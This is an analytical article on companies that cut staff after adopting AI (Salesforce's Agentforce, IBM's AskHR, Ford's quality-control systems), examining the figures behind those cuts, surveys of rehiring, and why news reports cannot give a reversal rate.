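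Salesforce sells business software, including Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that the company had cut its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 by using Agentforce. The AI and human staff had each held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff*.

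A 44% cut is large for an AI that handles half of the conversations. In the earlier call-center example, an assistant that closed half of the calls saved 30% of the hours before rework and upkeep, because the remaining calls were longer. If the 1.5 million conversations that Salesforce's AI handled had replaced the work of 4,000 people, each person would have handled 375 in about eight months, or roughly two a working day. A pace that low makes sense for technical problems that take support engineers hours, but an AI usually finishes the easier ones.

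Salesforce told TechRadar, for *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs*, that support cases had fallen and it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left. The company also moved displaced staff into sales, consulting and "customer success", according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. It had plenty of sales work for them, since Benioff said it had accumulated 100 million potential customers over 26 years and called none of them. The 4,000 is therefore how much the support team shrank, not how many people lost their jobs.

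It is unclear whether the AI removed the work or some of it moved to other teams. A customer-success manager who explains a product to a confused client may be doing what a support engineer did before. The fall in support cases is some evidence that the work went away, but only a labor account covering the other teams could confirm it.

The cut appears to have stood. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* that by August 2026 Salesforce had reached its third round of layoffs of the year, which covered 133 jobs in Washington state and San Francisco. The legal filings for that round don't cite AI, although Benioff credits it. The layoffs are only indirect evidence that the cut stood, because Salesforce could have moved people back into support while laying off others.

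### IBM

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of several hundred human resources staff (Shibu, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*). IBM's assistant, AskHR, answers employees' questions and handles tasks such as vacation requests. The company's total employment rose because it spent the savings on more programmers and salespeople.

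Accounts of the story usually cite the figure that AskHR automates 94% of routine inquiries. That figure leaves out the department's non-routine work and doesn't show how long the inquiries used to take. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, a case study of the product for potential customers, gives a more useful number, which is that AskHR processed more than a million transactions in 2024.

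The number of posts the tool could replace depends on how much staff time it saves, which has not been measured. If each transaction took a person half an hour, a million a year would take 500,000 hours, or about 290 full-time posts at 1,700 hours each, which fits "several hundred". At five minutes each, they would take about 49 posts. Half an hour is reasonable for a promotion that needs several approvals, but not for finding a pay statement, which employees may have been able to do on a website anyway.

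IBM had been refining AskHR for six years, so it had much more experience with its tool than Klarna or the Commonwealth Bank had with theirs. That makes a lasting cut more plausible. But SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, notes that IBM did not say when it made the cuts, so nobody outside the company can compare staff hours or service quality before and after.

### Reversals that grew in the retelling

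By Ford's own account, it had relied too much on automated quality control. *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that over three years the company "hired, promoted or brought back" about 350 veteran engineers to find faults before parts reached the factory floor. This differs from the often-cited version, told in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026), in which Ford fired its engineers, replaced them with AI and then had to hire them back. *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality control fails* (Cabili, 2026) reports that many of the company's most experienced engineers had left before Ford could use their knowledge.

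Ford has not given a figure to justify replacing 350 engineers with AI, and its account does not show that it dismissed them for that purpose. Some of the 350 had never left the company and were promoted. The AI systems inspected designs and parts and did not assist office staff. The case is still evidence about quality, because Charles Poon, a vice president, admitted that Ford had wrongly expected AI and a set of design requirements to be enough.

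Ford kept the AI, and the veterans overhauled it. Ford rose from tenth among mainstream brands to first in the 2026 JD Power survey of new-car quality. It added engineers and improved its software over the same period, so we can't tell from the ranking how much each change contributed.

The reported size of IBM's cuts has also grown. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* describes 8,000 dismissals followed by quiet rehiring, whereas IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke of several hundred posts. The larger number may come from 2023, when Krishna predicted that AI could eventually replace up to 30% of certain functions. IBM says it is tripling its entry-level hiring, but for jobs that need skills such as directing AI agents, so the hiring doesn't show that the old human resources posts came back.

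### How early numbers lead to early cuts

Employers can count an assistant's conversations from its first day, but it takes longer to find out whether a smaller team can manage. Customers need time to come back with unsolved problems, backlogs build up slowly, and overtime hides the staff shortage at first. An employer that decides after a month has therefore seen most of the assistant's apparent benefit and few of its drawbacks. Klarna published its 700 figure after a month, and some employers cut jobs before the assistant is in use.

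Employers also tend to compare the assistant with a written description of the job. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that workers do many things that no job description mentions, such as calling an impromptu meeting or sensing that a colleague is upset. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, added that companies often document their procedures poorly. If a support agent informally warns the billing team about a recurring mistake, the warnings don't appear in the records of closed chats. When the agent leaves, the warnings stop and billing complaints rise.

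Waiting for better evidence costs money, so an early cut isn't always careless. Suppose an employer could remove 20 posts that cost $100,000 a month in total, and that reversing a mistaken cut would cost $1 million in severance, recruitment and training. Waiting six months would cost $600,000 in unneeded staff if the assistant works, and save $1 million if it doesn't. On average, waiting is cheaper if the chance that the cut is a mistake is above 37.5%. If three months were enough to find out, that threshold would fall to about 23%.

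This calculation leaves out the harm to customers and to the people who lose their jobs. The employer can also lower the cost of waiting by not replacing people who resign. But the result depends on the chance of a mistake, which an employer can't estimate from a count of conversations.

### Surveys of rehiring

Several firms have run surveys to measure how often employers reverse job cuts. These firms sell services to employers, and some would profit if employers believed that cutting staff for AI was risky. HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* covers a Canadian survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, whose American survey Hong also reports. Tilo (2026) describes a survey by Careerminds, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* cites one by Orgvue.

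| Survey | What the firm sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHL, October 2026 | Tests of job candidates and staff | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back |
| Robert Half, July 2026 | Recruitment and temporary staff | American hiring managers | 32% of those whose organizations cut posts because of AI had reinstated the same or similar ones |
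| Robert Half, Canada | Recruitment and temporary staff | 1,365 hiring managers | 34% of employers that cut posts during early AI adoption had reinstated them |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Help for laid-off workers | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of those that made AI-led cuts had refilled at least a quarter of the posts |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Workforce planning software | Over 1,000 senior business leaders | 55% of those who made AI cuts called them the wrong decision |

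The SHL result is too large to take literally. Among its American respondents, 19.1% said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had then asked them back. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so that share would be some 30 million people. That is about 140 times as many as the job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023, by Challenger's count. Unannounced cuts can't plausibly explain such a gap. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties, or a layoff they only suspected was due to AI.

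SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) notes that respondents were reporting what they had been told, and that being asked back does not mean being rehired. The survey, conducted in June and July 2026, covered only people who had jobs at the time, so it missed anyone who had lost a job and not found another. Fortune's headline presents the 19% as a share of the workers AI replaced, but it is a share of all American respondents.

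Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" cut posts after adopting AI and later added them back, which reads like a share of all employers. Hong's 32% is a share of only those employers that had cut posts. If a fifth of employers had made such cuts, that would be about 6% of all employers.

When Robert Half asked American managers why they had brought posts back, 40% said the posts needed knowledge of the organization that AI couldn't replace, and 38% said the AI needed more oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased demand, which isn't evidence against the assistant. A company whose sales grow by half may need its old posts back even if the software works as expected.

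In September, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they laid off because of AI, often at a much higher cost. The announcement doesn't include the method behind that number, and Gartner sells advice to the executives it is warning. In February, Gartner (2026) had forecast that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. That forecast is a share of companies, not employees, so a company that cut 100 people and rehired five would count in full toward it, while only 5% of the company's cuts would count toward the September figure.

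Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders is better evidence than either forecast. Only 20% had reduced agent numbers because of AI, and most said that staffing was steady while they served more customers. At the time, most customer service employers had therefore made no such cuts to reverse.

Forecasters also disagree about what returning staff will earn. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower pay. Domestic job records would show a job that reopened abroad as a lasting cut. Forrester also reports that 55% of employers regret their AI cuts. Orgvue gives the same figure, so the two may come from the same survey.

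Employment records give a much lower number. HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* cites data from the workforce analytics firm Visier showing that employers rehire 5.3% of the people they let go. The figure covers layoffs for any reason and counts only returning people, not posts refilled by someone new, so employers could be restoring well over 5.3% of the posts they cut.

### Why cases cannot give a rate

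Bussewitz writes that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Counting news reports won't give the rate, because the press hears about some outcomes much more often than others. Suppose that 100 companies cut posts because of AI and 20 reverse the cuts, a true rate of 20%. If the press reports half of the reversals and one in 20 of the lasting cuts, readers will see ten reversals and four lasting cuts, and might conclude that 71% of cuts are reversed. If companies hide most reversals and advertise their successes, the press might report two reversals and 20 lasting cuts, which suggests a rate of 9%.

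SHL's Lucy Beaumont told Bussewitz that companies have a reason to keep reversals quiet, since investors may have welcomed the original cut. The Commonwealth Bank's reversal became public because the staff union could take the dispute to a tribunal. A bank without a union might have paid overtime for a few months and then advertised the posts under another title. Salesforce and IBM, by contrast, had a commercial reason to publicize their cuts, since both sell AI products of the kind they credit with replacing staff.

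An employer that has cut too many jobs can also avoid rehiring by letting customers wait longer or leaving more of their problems unsolved, and the cut will then look like a lasting success. Service at Salesforce and IBM may not have declined, but their public figures on conversations and inquiries could not show it if it had.

To estimate how often job cuts are reversed, researchers would have to choose the companies before knowing the outcomes. They could take every employer that attributed cuts to AI in one month of Challenger's records and follow each for two years, checking whether the work had returned under another job title, through a contractor or in another country, and whether customers were waiting longer or coming back more often with unresolved problems. The sample would still miss employers that cut jobs without announcing it, but it would include the cuts that nobody had a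 reason to write about.
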